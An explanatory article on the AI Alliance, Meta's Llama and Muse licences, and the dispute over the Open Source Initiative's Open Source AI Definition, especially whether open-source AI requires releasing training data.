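# The AI Alliance and the dispute over what counts as open-source AI

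## What open source meant before AI, and why the AI Alliance was formed

The AI Alliance is a coalition of companies, universities, research agencies and non-profits that promotes open-source artificial intelligence. IBM and Meta launched it on 5 December 2023. The term "open source" comes from software, and people who build AI disagree about how to apply it to their field. Some call a model open source if anyone can download it, while others also require the release of its training data. Three texts now differ on where to draw the line: the licence Meta wrote for its Llama models, the Open Source AI Definition that the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the definition for software, published in October 2024, and the working definition the Alliance published in 2025. The Alliance is separate from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a cybersecurity group that Nvidia launched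 in July 2026, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported.

### Open source as a rule for software

Programmers write a program as source code, which people can read and edit, and a compiler turns it into instructions for a machine. A company that ships only the machine instructions keeps control of the program, because customers can run it but will find it very hard to understand or change. In the 1980s, the programmer Richard Stallman and the free software movement set out to end this practice.

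The Free Software Foundation's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed copies. These are usually shortened to use, study, modify and share. Anyone may sell free software, and a program does not qualify if its licence forbids commercial use. The Foundation also requires access to the source code, because studying a program and passing on changed versions depend on it. The term "open source" came later and reflects a different philosophy, but the Foundation says nearly all open-source programs are also free software.

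OSI turned the idea into a ten-point test for licences, the Open Source Definition (OSD), which it derived from the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-built operating system. Point 2 in the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) requires a program to come with its source code, in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". If a country raises its sales tax from 20% to 21%, for example, a programmer with the source code of a till program can change one number and compile it again. Point 2 also bars vendors from supplying deliberately scrambled code or a half-translated intermediate version instead, because nobody would choose to work from either.

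Under point 5, a licence may not discriminate against any person or group, and under point 6 it may not keep anyone from using the program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. OSI's stated aim for point 6 was to stop licence traps that shut out commercial users. OSI's 2023 statement *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* adds that nobody can know in advance what a technology will turn out to be good for, and gives the example of the Linux kernel, which ended up in medical devices, airplanes and rockets. A licence fails these tests even if it bars only one competitor or only uses that most people would deplore.

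### The parts of a language model

A language model is only partly a program. Most of the download is a file of weights, numbers the model learned in training that determine its output for a given input. Large models have billions of weights, but a model with one weight is enough to show the difficulty.

Suppose a developer wants to predict the price of a flat from its floor area and has three sales to learn from: 50 square metres for 150,000 euros, 80 for 240,000 and 100 for 600,000. The last price is a typing error for 300,000. The developer assumes that price equals *w* times area, and a training program picks the *w* that makes the squared errors as small as possible. In thousands of euros:

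*w* = (50 × 150 + 80 × 240 + 100 × 600) / (50² + 80² + 100²) ≈ 4.6

Without the typing error, the same procedure gives exactly 3.

This toy has the same parts as a language model. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) divides a full release into 17 components. The seven below matter most for the dispute. Most of the rest concern testing, or are copies of the weights that the developer saved partway through training.

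| Part | In the one-weight model | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The three sales | Often billions of documents |
| Data-processing code | A script that strips the euro signs | Programs that clean, filter and format the text |
| Training code | The least-squares procedure | The training loop and its settings, including any later fine-tuning |
| Architecture | The formula price = *w* × area | The layout of the network, for instance a transformer |
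| Weights | 4.6 | Billions of numbers |
| Inference code | A program that multiplies an area by 4.6 | Software that loads the weights and produces text |
| Documentation | A note on where the sales came from | A technical report, plus summaries of the model and its data |

None of the seven does for the model what source code does for a program. Someone who has only the weight can use the model and change it, by setting *w* to 4 or by fitting it further to new sales, but can't find the typing error from the number 4.6. Someone who has only the data can spot the error but still not know where 4.6 came from, since a training program that minimises absolute errors instead of squared ones picks *w* = 3 from the same faulty sales. Someone who has only the training code can't reproduce the weight, because the code needs the data to run on.

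The till program's source code served for any change anybody might want to make, but the preferred form for modifying an AI model depends on the change. A developer who wants a language model to write better Welsh will start with the finished weights and train them a little further, because training from scratch costs far more. A developer who wants a model that never learned from certain medical records needs the training data and the code that processed it.

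Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, explains the limits of treating a model's weights as a compiled program and all its other parts as the source. A well-kept software project can guarantee that the same source always compiles to the same file, so anyone can check that the two match. A trained model also depends on the random numbers drawn during training, the exact versions of the underlying software, and the chips. Someone with every published part may therefore end up with different weights, and cannot confirm that the developer's weights came from those parts. Better engineering can solve some of this, and Hatta cites researchers who reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly. For large language models, the cost of retraining is a further obstacle. A more basic flaw in the comparison is that developers routinely modify weights, while programmers rarely choose to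 edit compiled programs.

There is a legal mismatch as well as a technical one. Open-source licences cover code, but White and colleagues classify weights as data. Many developers still release their weights under a software licence such as Apache 2.0, which White and colleagues call an untested legal grey area. They think a data licence would fit better, because most software licences do not mention data or the right to modify it.

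Users disagree about what this means for AI. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers, found that one camp equates open source with being able to rebuild the model, and so demands data, training code and weights, while another is satisfied with open inference code. A member of the second camp argued that no traditional definition required users to be able to rebuild a program's non-code assets. That is true of the OSD's text, but it is weak support for a conclusion about AI, because the OSD's ten points are about programs, and an ordinary program's behaviour doesn't come from its assets.

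### The launch of the Alliance

In 2023 the best-known models were closed. OpenAI and Google let customers send requests to their models but not download them, and gave competition and safety as their reasons. Meta had released Llama 2 for download that summer, and IBM had backed the open-source operating system Linux since the 1990s. In *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, Darío Gil, then IBM's head of research, complained to Weiss (2023) that talk about AI had revolved around "a very small number of institutions", but did not name them when asked.

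The AI Alliance launched two weeks after OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. In *The future of AI is too important*, Gil (2023) cited the episode as a reason not to leave the technology to a few companies. The episode cannot have been the reason the alliance was formed, because Gil also wrote that the organisers had been working on it for six months.

Regulation was probably a stronger motive. European officials were due to meet the next day to settle the EU's AI Act, and were still debating an exemption for "free and open-source AI components". In the United States, President Biden had ordered a study of powerful models with widely available weights. *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had accused OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" for rules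 that would favour their own models, and that IBM's head of government affairs spoke of regulatory capture. On the other side, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that commercial incentives against open source existed, but also worried about future systems too dangerous to release. David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed to election disinformation as an existing risk.

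The AI Alliance's launch statement named more than 50 founding members and collaborators; *Champion for Openness*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, counted 57. They included

- chipmakers and older computing firms, among them AMD, Intel, Dell, Oracle and Sony;
- AI start-ups such as Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, and Stability AI, which makes image generators;
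- public bodies and laboratories such as NASA, the US National Science Foundation and CERN;
- universities on several continents, and non-profits such as the Linux Foundation.

OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Anthropic were missing from the Alliance, which was unsurprising because it had set itself against them. *Champion for Openness* noted that the developers of Mistral and GPT-Neo were also missing, which was less obvious. Both had released popular models under more permissive terms than Meta's, so they had a better claim to the word "open" by the standards of software.

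The AI Alliance set itself six objectives. Its members would build benchmarks and safety tools, advance "open foundation models" (large general-purpose models that others can adapt), and support software for a wider range of AI chips. They would also train students and researchers, inform the public and policymakers, and encourage open development. Working groups would carry out these plans under a governing board and a technical committee. Gil told Weiss that the governance details were still undecided.

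### What the founders meant by "open"

The launch statement does not define open-source AI. It repeatedly uses the phrases "open innovation" and "open science", which describe a way of working and set no criteria for models. In the statement, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said the Alliance would help everyone make progress "whether models are shared openly or not". The membership criteria in the AI Alliance's *Open innovation in AI is essential* are agreement with the mission, a commitment to significant projects, a contribution to the diversity of views and a reputation in the field. Members do not have to release a model, or use any particular licence if they do.

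The founders knew about the gap. In *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate*, Lazzaro (2023) asked Sriram Raghavan, a vice president of AI research at IBM, how the Alliance defined "open". Raghavan did not want to say that the Alliance had a position yet. Raghavan wanted a working group to form one, and expected it to recognise "different levels of gradation". The group might, for example, draw up a framework for releasing models at several levels of openness.

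That idea is reasonable because a developer can publish any subset of a model's parts. It also breaks with the software tradition, in which a licence either meets the OSD or does not. Lazzaro suspected that Meta, already criticised for calling Llama 2 open source, was changing the ideals instead of meeting them. This suspicion fits Meta's interests but explains less about the other members, since a university or a space agency gains little from a looser definition. If the coalition had insisted on the OSD from the start, it would have had to turn away Meta, one of its two founders.

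It would have had to turn away others as well. The launch statement credits members with "some of today's most used open models" and names Llama 2, Stable Diffusion, StarCoder and BLOOM. At least three of these four came with restrictions on use, which point 6 of the OSD forbids. Release terms already varied widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, as a model whose weights, data and code anyone can download, subject to limits on use, whereas Llama models come with inference code but no training code. BLOOM's makers released far more than Meta did, but White and colleagues still class BLOOM as "source-available", their term for a release that people can inspect but whose licence is too restrictive to count as open.

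Such restrictions were common by then. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) counted 41,700 repositories under "responsible AI" licences, the family that includes BLOOM's, in January 2024, and another 3,566 under the Llama 2 licence. Fuller releases were possible, at least for small models. In the month the Alliance launched, *LLM360* (2023) presented two models of seven billion weights each, together with their training code, the training data in the order it was used, and copies of the weights saved during training.

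Of the four models in the launch statement, Llama 2 drew the most criticism. Months before the Alliance was formed, the Open Source Initiative had asked Meta to stop calling the model open source, though it conceded that it was unclear whether the term could apply to a language model at all.

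## Meta's Llama licence and the charge of open-washing

Meta called Llama 2 open source from its release on 18 July 2023. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in the announcement that "open source drives innovation" because it lets many more developers build with new technology. The same day, Fortune (2023) pointed out a little-noticed clause in the licence that excluded the largest technology companies. Critics have since accused Meta of open-washing, which means calling a product open when its terms or missing parts deny the freedoms the word implies. They object mainly to Llama's terms.

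Meta wrote the licence itself and issues a new version with each release. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) gives users a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, copy, change and redistribute the model, and they own the changes they make. But it also defines the model and its manuals as "Meta's proprietary" materials. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) compares the two earlier licences, which both contain the same phrase.

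Several conditions limit this permission. The table shows which versions contain each one, and whether it breaks the OSD's ban on discrimination against persons or groups (point 5) or against fields of use (point 6).

| Condition | Versions | OSD point broken |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | All since Llama 2 | 5 |
| Users must obey Meta's acceptable use policy | All since Llama 2 | 6 |
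| Nobody may use Llama's output to improve other language models | Llama 2 and 3 | 6 |
| Models trained on Llama's output must have names that begin with "Llama" | Since Llama 3.1 | Neither |
| People and companies based in the EU get no rights to multimodal models | Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 | 5 |

### The user threshold

A company must request a separate licence from Meta if it had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before a Llama version came out, which for Llama 2 was June 2023. Meta may grant or refuse the licence "in its sole discretion". According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, people who use the company's online services, software or devices all count as users. Users of affiliated companies also count, so even a ten-person subsidiary of a company above the threshold needs permission.

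Meta counts a company's users only once per version, so a start-up that later grows past 700 million users keeps its rights to the model it already has but would need permission for the next one. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* sets the same threshold as Llama 2's licence, counted at the Llama 4 release date. Under the Llama 3.2 licence, the threshold does not apply to a company that receives Llama as part of a finished product for end users.

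Very few companies are this large, so the clause doesn't affect ordinary developers. Fortune described it as a move to lock out rivals, in line with Meta's history as a fierce competitor. The clause still breaks point 5, though it may be sound business.

### The acceptable use policy

Since Llama 2, Meta's licence has included a list of forbidden uses, so anyone who uses the model in one of those ways breaks the licence. Under the Llama 3.2 terms, Meta may then end the agreement. If it does, the user must delete the model.

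One of the forbidden uses is operating critical infrastructure. Meta gives the example of an electric company that wants Llama's help managing the city of Burlington's grid. The policy prohibits this, but the company could still use Llama for work unrelated to running the grid. Researchers, government agencies and others who want to use Llama for a prohibited purpose can write to Meta, which considers requests case by case.

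OSI objected in 2023 that Llama's acceptable use policy rules out work that might greatly benefit society, such as work on critical infrastructure and controlled substances. An open-source licence would let an electric company decide for itself whether to use Llama.

OSI also criticised the licence's requirement that users comply with the law. It asked what happens when countries' laws conflict, or when a law is unjust. Users have to obey the law anyway, but the requirement makes breaking it a breach of their agreement with Meta as well. A newspaper that used Llama to translate reporting its government had banned, for example, could lose the right to use the model.

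### Training other models on Llama's output

Developers often train a smaller model on thousands of example answers written by a large one. Meta prohibited this in the Llama 2 licence unless the model being trained was Llama 2 or derived from it, and kept the ban in the Llama 3 licence. The ban applied to hobbyists and Google alike, and it ruled out an entire field of use, building other language models.

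Meta replaced the ban with a naming rule when it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. A developer who generates training data with Llama 3.1 and then distributes the resulting model must put "Llama" at the start of the model's name. Meta suggests "Llama Xxxx". A developer whose product contains Llama itself must prominently display the words "Built with Llama". Meta does not consider a mention on the last page of a four-page article prominent enough.

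The change removed a clear breach of point 6. Neither point 5 nor point 6 forbids a naming rule, but this one would be awkward if other developers adopted it. Nobody could comply when naming a model trained on the output of two developers who each required the first word of the name.

### The exclusion of EU users

With Llama 3.2, in September 2024, Meta began to withhold its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies in the European Union. It put the exclusion in the use policy rather than the main text of the licence. The Llama 4 policy, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public database of licence texts, denies the licence rights to anyone "domiciled in" the EU and any company with a principal place of business there. End users of a product that contains the model are exempt.

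The exclusion therefore depends on where the licence holder is based, which leads to some odd results. According to Meta, an engineer who lives in the EU and works for an American company may use the models at work but not for private projects. The American company may have developers in its EU office build a product with the models, and may sell that product across the EU. But an affiliate based in the EU may not help develop or distribute the product. In its answers about the exclusion, Meta gives no reason for it.

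The EU exclusion is the clearest breach of point 5 in any version of the licence, because it affects every developer who lives in any of 27 countries, whereas the user threshold affects only a few very large companies.

### The objections from OSI and the Free Software Foundation

In its first statement, on Llama 2 in July 2023, OSI accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". OSI argued that a licence limiting competitors' use of Llama is not open source, though it did not dispute that Meta might want such a limit.

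The Free Software Foundation evaluated the Llama 3.1 licence in January 2025 and concluded that "this is not a free software license and you should not use it" (quoted in Slashdot's *FSF*). The Foundation argued that the licence denies users their freedom and also claims for Meta powers that only elected lawmakers should exercise. This second argument goes further than OSI's. A licence's list of forbidden uses resembles a criminal code, but a company writes it and can change it for the next version. However, Meta cannot fine or imprison anyone who breaks its rules, although it can take away their licence.

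The Open Source Initiative (OSI) returned to the subject in February 2025 with *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, which endorsed the Foundation's evaluation. It found that the Llama 3.x licences fail points 5 and 6 of the OSD and do not grant the freedom to use a program for any purpose. It urged readers to press Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, to change the licence. OSI also wrote that the newer licences exclude everyone in the EU from using "the model", which is too broad, because the exclusion covers only multimodal models and does not apply to end users.

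By then OSI had published its Open Source AI Definition, which Llama 2 also fails, but OSI wrote that there was no need to bring up the definition. The objection to the licence is separate from the argument over training data, so resolving one would not resolve the other. Even if Meta published all of Llama's training data and code, the licence would still bar Burlington's electric company from running its grid with the model and require a company with 700 million users to get Meta's permission.

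OSI had a tactical reason to insist on this separation, because some critics of its new definition had linked their complaints to Meta's use of the term. OSI replied that its quarrel with Meta was older than the definition, and it was, by more than a year. It also accused these critics of supporting Meta's open-washing. That doesn't follow, because someone can consistently think that OSI's definition is too lax and that Llama's licence is unacceptable.

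### Meta's defence

Meta's FAQ includes the question "Are Llama models open source?" Meta responds that it uses "a bespoke commercial license", meant to keep the models widely available while guarding against misuse, but does not say yes or no. It adds that it wants to enable more innovation in research and business. Elsewhere on the page, Meta calls the licence "permissive", a word that software developers usually reserve for licences with few conditions beyond attribution, such as Apache 2.0.

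Concern about misuse can justify the acceptable use policy. Meta cannot take back the weights once people have downloaded them, but the licence at least gives it grounds to act against a company that openly abuses the model. The policy will do little to stop criminals. Concern about misuse does not explain the user threshold, since the number of customers a company has is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. It also does not explain why a model trained on Llama's output must include "Llama" in its name.

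Zuckerberg's original argument, that openness brings in more developers, holds up better. Nearly every developer is below the threshold and has no plans to operate critical infrastructure such as a power grid, so the Llama licence lets them do much the same work as an open-source licence would, free of charge.

The difference matters when a user's interests conflict with Meta's. Under the Llama 3.2 terms, a publisher that sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes its copyright loses its Llama licence on the day it files. Under Apache 2.0's much narrower clause, a user who brings a patent suit over the software loses only the patent licence.

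The dispute resumed in 2025 over a Linux Foundation paper on open-source AI, which Meta had sponsored. Critics repeated the charge of open-washing and objected that the Linux Foundation, one of the best-known names in open-source software, was lending credibility to Meta's use of the term "open source".

### What the label is worth under EU law

In the European Union, the label can also save a developer work. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement but must still meet the other two.

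Llama's licence does not qualify for this exemption. In its July 2025 guidelines on how it interprets the Act, the European Commission lists terms that disqualify a licence, including restrictions triggered by the number of users and limits to research or non-commercial use. OSI had reached the same conclusion about Llama's user threshold two years earlier.

The exemption does not cover the largest models, whatever their licence. Constantin (2026) reported in September 2026, in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, that it does not apply to models classified as carrying systemic risk, which include frontier releases. Developers of small or medium-sized models have more to gain from a licence that meets the Commission's test.

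### Meta's releases after Llama

Meta followed Llama with a new family of models called Muse. The first, Muse Spark, arrived in April 2026 as a closed model.

Meta resumed publishing weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights designed to run on users' own computers. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which OSI approves and which has none of the conditions that OSI and the Free Software Foundation had objected to. Amanda Brock, the head of OpenUK, a British industry body for open technology, welcomed a "true open source licence without any commercial restrictions". Saini (2026) reports in *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* that Brock still did not consider the model fully open source, because Meta had released only the weights and withheld the training data, the code and other components.

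The release also had a political purpose. Geo News' *Meta launches new AI model Muse Glimmer as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg called the same day for lower American barriers to open-source models so that they could compete with Chinese ones.

Meta did not extend Glimmer's terms to its larger models. Constantin reported that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in early September without deciding whether to publish its weights. In October it introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, as closed products. A few days later, on 15 October, it published the weights of the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open under a new Muse Model License. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free.

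Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, found nearly every kind of restriction in it that the newsletter had criticised over the years. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, lists four:

- Products that use the model must display "Built with Muse".
- Companies above a revenue threshold, which Lambert gives as $20 million a month, need a separate licence to deploy the model in their products.
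- Users must accept an acceptable use policy.
- The conditions extend to derived models and to the model's output, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train other models on that output.

The terms allow internal research and internal applications, but they are harder on developers than Llama 4's in two respects. It is again unclear whether developers may use the model to train other models, which Meta had expressly permitted since Llama 3.1. The size limit also affects far more companies, because many mid-sized firms earn $20 million a month ($240 million a year) but have far fewer than 700 million users. The limit's purpose seems to have changed as well. The Llama threshold kept the model from Meta's largest rivals, while Lambert notes that other developers of open models use revenue limits to get a share of what companies earn by reselling access to those models.

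It is unclear how much these conditions matter in practice. Lambert observes that almost nobody complied with the "Built with" rule for Llama, that no court has tested the new licence, and that Meta will probably pursue only egregious violations. So far, licences have not determined which models people adopt. Lambert still considers a complicated, non-standard licence an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back.

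Meta has become more careful about the term "open-source". Its developer website calls Muse Glimmer "open-weight", even though the model has an open-source licence. The announcement of Muse Spark Open also calls that model "open-weight" throughout. It uses "open-source" only once, to describe Ice Cubes, another developer's app for the social network Mastodon. Meta had used the app to test the model's programming skills.

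## The Open Source AI Definition and the argument over training data

OSI released version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) on 28 October 2024. Point 2 of the OSD requires the preferred form for modifying a program, and OSI wanted to settle what that form is for a trained model. The Open Source Initiative lists three things a developer must release:

- data information, a description of the training data detailed enough "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system", under terms OSI approves;
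- the complete source code used to train and run the system, including the programs that processed and filtered the data, under a licence OSI approves;
- the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings, under terms OSI approves.

OSI asks for "terms" rather than a licence for the weights because nobody yet knows whether copyright covers them. Whatever the legal form, users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. Llama's conditions therefore disqualify it, regardless of its training data. OSI applies the same three requirements to weights on their own, so a developer cannot avoid them by calling only the weights open source.

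The demand for training code goes beyond the OSD, which never required programmers to publish their compilers. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that training code, unlike a compiler, is not a standard tool.

### Four classes of data

The same FAQ sorts training data into four classes by what the law lets a developer do with it. A developer may train an open-source AI on data from any of the four classes.

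| Class | What it covers | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Data that anyone may copy, change and pass on | Share the data |
| Public | Data that anyone can inspect while it stays online | Say where to find it |
| Obtainable | Data that others can get, possibly for a fee | Say where to get it |
| Unshareable | Data the developer cannot pass on, such as personal information | Describe its content, origin and collection in detail |

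The FAQ requires developers to share open data, but the definition does not. The definition requires a full description of all the data, a list of the publicly available data and a list of the data that third parties supply. A developer who compiled a dataset from freely licensed texts and kept it private could therefore meet the definition's wording and still break the FAQ's rule. Much of the later argument stems from this difference, because OSI's defenders tend to cite the FAQ's rule, while its critics tend to cite the definition's wording.

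### How OSI arrived at the data rule

OSI began work on the definition in 2022 and at first planned to finish in 2025. Its partners thought that was too slow because they feared that "open source AI" would lose any clear meaning in the meantime and that EU regulators would write their own definition. The board set a deadline of October 2024 and required the definition to include examples of real systems that meet it, which ruled out any standard too strict for existing models.

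In February 2024, four groups of volunteers each examined one system: Llama 2, BLOOM, the language model Pythia or the computer vision library OpenCV. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) lists 32 members across the groups. Working from a draft of the Model Openness Framework, they voted on which components people need to use, study, modify and share each system. OSI added up the votes and ranked the components. Inference code, training code, architecture and parameters were ranked "required", and data-processing code "likely required". Training datasets were ranked "maybe required", level with research papers and user documentation. OSI set the cutoff for what its definition would require just above them, and later described that choice as arbitrary.

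Members of the AI Alliance had a small part in this. The Llama 2 group had eight members, including two Meta employees and one from Intel. Google, Microsoft and Samsung, none of them founding members of the Alliance, had employees in the other groups.

A month before the release, a member of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) forum recounted the ballots and found a flaw. The OSI thread *We heard you* shows that only one of the four groups, Llama 2, could vote −1 to say that a component was not required. OSI had subtracted those votes from the combined total, so the Llama 2 group could cancel other groups' votes.

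Without the negative votes, training datasets had 28 votes: 11 from the BLOOM group, 10 from OpenCV, 4 from Pythia and 3 from Llama 2. That was three more than "training, validation and testing code", which OSI had classed as required. The comparison may understate support for code, because the recount lists another 13 votes for "training code" separately.

OSI accepted the analysis and apologised. In its final account, it still maintains that counting the −1 votes as zeros did not change the results. Both positions are defensible, because the outcome depends on where one sets the cutoff. When the critic had a program sort the components into two clusters, training datasets fell in the upper one, but with three clusters they fell in the middle.

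Some forum members concluded that Meta had exploited the process. The critic pointed out that Meta's lawyer in the group had voted against requiring data every time. But by the same count, more than half of all the negative votes came from Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, who had voted to require training data for studying and modifying a system. The ballot was badly designed, but there is little sign in it that Meta planned the outcome. Zacchiroli described the vote on data as an even split and asked OSI not to call the result a consensus, and OSI agreed that it was not one. He also thought OSI was entitled to make a political decision, and later endorsed version 1.0.

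According to OSI, the vote had only supplied a hypothesis to test. The test was whether a definition that required training code and full details about the data, but not the data itself, would let in systems that were plainly not open.

### The check of 13 systems

To find out, volunteers reviewed 13 systems that their makers described as open, mostly in May 2024. OSI published these results:

| Result | Systems |
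|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (Allen Institute for AI), Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360), T5 (Google) |
| Would probably pass under different legal terms | BLOOM, StarCoder2, Falcon |
| Failed | Llama 2, Grok (X), Phi-2 (Microsoft), Mixtral (Mistral) |

Most reviewers never finished because they could not find the documents they needed to tell whether a developer had released each component. OSI's list gives no result for Arctic, Viking and OpenCV, three of the 13 systems. Some of the reviews that produced a result were not independent. An LLM360 employee assessed LLM360's models, and three of Pythia's four reviewers worked for EleutherAI, which built it. OSI does not treat the results as certifications, and decided to continue approving licences but not individual systems.

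The Open Source Initiative also changed its verdict on Falcon. In its *Explaining the concept of Data information*, written while the reviews were under way, Falcon fails regardless of its licence because its makers did not share data information. In the final list, Falcon needs only new legal terms to pass.

The results fit the hypothesis, since Llama 2, Grok and Phi-2 did not qualify. OSI also noticed that the developers who published their training and data-processing code were the same ones who published their datasets. This weakens the case for making data optional as much as it supports it, because requiring the data would have sorted these systems in nearly the same way.

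EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, an open dataset that went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement. OSI wrote that the Pile appeared to be legal to share in Japan, was the subject of a lawsuit in the United States and had an unclear status in the EU. If open-source AI required the dataset to be shared, Pythia might be open source only in Japan, and might have lost that status elsewhere when the Pile went offline, although the model had not changed. OSI added that closed developers had probably trained on the same material but were much harder to sue because they did not disclose it. A strict rule would therefore expose only the developers who disclosed their sources.

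### What people can do without the data

Weights and inference code are enough to run a model and to fine-tune it (train it further on new examples). These uses cover a large share of applications, according to a 2026 workshop summary in *Open source in the AI age*, from EOLE, a European event series on open-source law.

Other tasks require the training data. Interconnects' *If it's not fully closed ML, it's open* notes that the base model's training data is necessary both for replicating a model and for analysing risks such as copyright infringement and social bias. Removing unwanted material also depends on the data. A programmer who finds an advertising pop-up in open-source software can delete it from the source code and recompile the program. In a post to a Debian mailing list (2024), a developer argued that if a company trained a model to insert advertisements into its answers and hid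 the training data, nobody else could do the equivalent. That is slightly too strong, because fine-tuning can suppress a behaviour, but an outsider could not retrain the model without the advertisements or be sure that fine-tuning had removed them all.

Data information falls between these two cases, as the one-weight model of flat prices shows. Its developer would publish the least-squares code and describe the data as three flats sold in one city, with areas in square metres and prices in euros, copied by hand from an estate agent's list. A second developer could collect three other sales from the same city, run the code and get a weight of about 3, where the original had 4.6. The second developer would have a working model and good reason to distrust the original, but would still need the three original rows to find the typing error.

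### The hospital example

OSI's main argument for allowing unshareable data comes from medicine. Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect early cancer in its patients' scans. Privacy law may let the hospital train on the scans but not publish them. If the definition required the data, the model could never be open source, even if the hospital released everything else. Under OSAID, the hospital publishes the weights, the code and a detailed description of how doctors selected and labelled the scans, which patients they came from and what the hospital filtered out. A second hospital can then build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients, train its own version and share what it learns.

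Some medical models have no dataset to publish. In federated learning, each hospital trains a shared model on its own records and passes on only the resulting changes to the weights, so nobody gathers the records in one place. OSI asked whether a rule requiring the dataset would exclude every model trained this way.

The bargain looks less generous to the second hospital, which can check the first hospital's description only for internal consistency. If the description omits that one scanner produced most of the positive cases, the second hospital may never learn that the model's predictions depend partly on which scanner was used. A small clinic with few patients cannot build a comparable dataset, so it cannot use its freedom to retrain the model. Both can still run and fine-tune the model, but they could do that with an open-weight release too.

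The hospital example is a good argument for having an exception, but not for one as wide as the FAQ's, which allows developers to withhold data "for explainable reasons". DEVOPSdigest's *Can We Move Forward with the Open Source AI Definition?* objects that vendors can always find a plausible reason. A company that trained a chatbot on its customers' private messages could cite privacy just as the hospital does. The article argues that a model is not open source if its maker cannot share the data, since the OSD protects users' rights and was never meant to be convenient for vendors.

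### The critics who want the data released

The security technologist Bruce Schneier called the definition "terrible" within two weeks of its release. He argued in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024) that a neural network's training data is its source code, because the data is how the model gets programmed. He also objected that the definition allows secret training data and secret mechanisms, and he suspected that industry had co-opted OSI.

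Stefano Maffulli, then OSI's executive director, replied in the comments that developers must publish all their code and whatever data they can legally share. This answers the objection about secret mechanisms, but on data it relies on the FAQ's rule rather than the definition's wording. Maffulli also denied that OSI had been serving companies such as Meta, saying they were "vehemently opposing" the definition. In another post to a Debian mailing list (2024), a participant in the drafting who had fought unsuccessfully to make data mandatory similarly reported that Meta was lobbying EU regulators to adopt its own meaning of open source AI instead of OSAID. Meta's models also fail the definition, which suggests that the company did not capture the process.

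OSI disputes the claim that data is source code, arguing that nobody writes a model's behaviour into its data the way people write the Linux kernel's source code line by line. It adds that developers don't necessarily start from the data when they change a trained model, which is true of fine-tuning but not of removing material. However, OSI partly concedes the point in its FAQ by counting "all legally shareable data" as part of the preferred form for modification.

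Bruce Perens, who drafted the original OSD, and the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free-software projects, also want developers to release the data. OSI generally replies that such a rule would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data. Some critics suggested that developers publish synthetic data in place of records they cannot share. OSI rejected this idea as expensive and untested at scale.

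The niche has since grown. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) welcomed new open datasets such as EleutherAI's Common Pile, and described OLMo as a project to train models entirely on open datasets. In February 2026 the company Pleias released Common Corpus 2.5, which it describes as in the public domain or permissively licensed. EOLE puts the dataset's size at about 2.27 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). OSI's reply is therefore weaker for general language models, though it still holds for medicine.

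The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which promotes open technology for development, endorsed OSAID at its launch but applies a stricter rule on training data in its own standard. OSI has no objection and cites that standard as an example of how others can add requirements to its baseline. Schneier proposed instead to keep "open source" for systems that come with their data and to call the hospital's model "open weights". That would put the hospital, which published its training code and a full account of its data, under the same label as a company that published only weights.

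### The case for a different word

*The Narrows Bridge* (2024), by Stephen O'Grady, an analyst at the research firm RedMonk, appeared six days before OSAID. It argues, against both camps, that "open source" describes source code and should not extend to AI at all. O'Grady thought any workable definition would require compromises over data. OSI would have to explain four classes of data to an audience with no patience for nuance, while critics could simply say that OSI requires all the source code for software but not all the data for AI. Worse, distrust of the new definition could spread to OSI's existing definition of open-source software. O'Grady also doubted that a new definition would restrain Meta, which had ignored the existing one.

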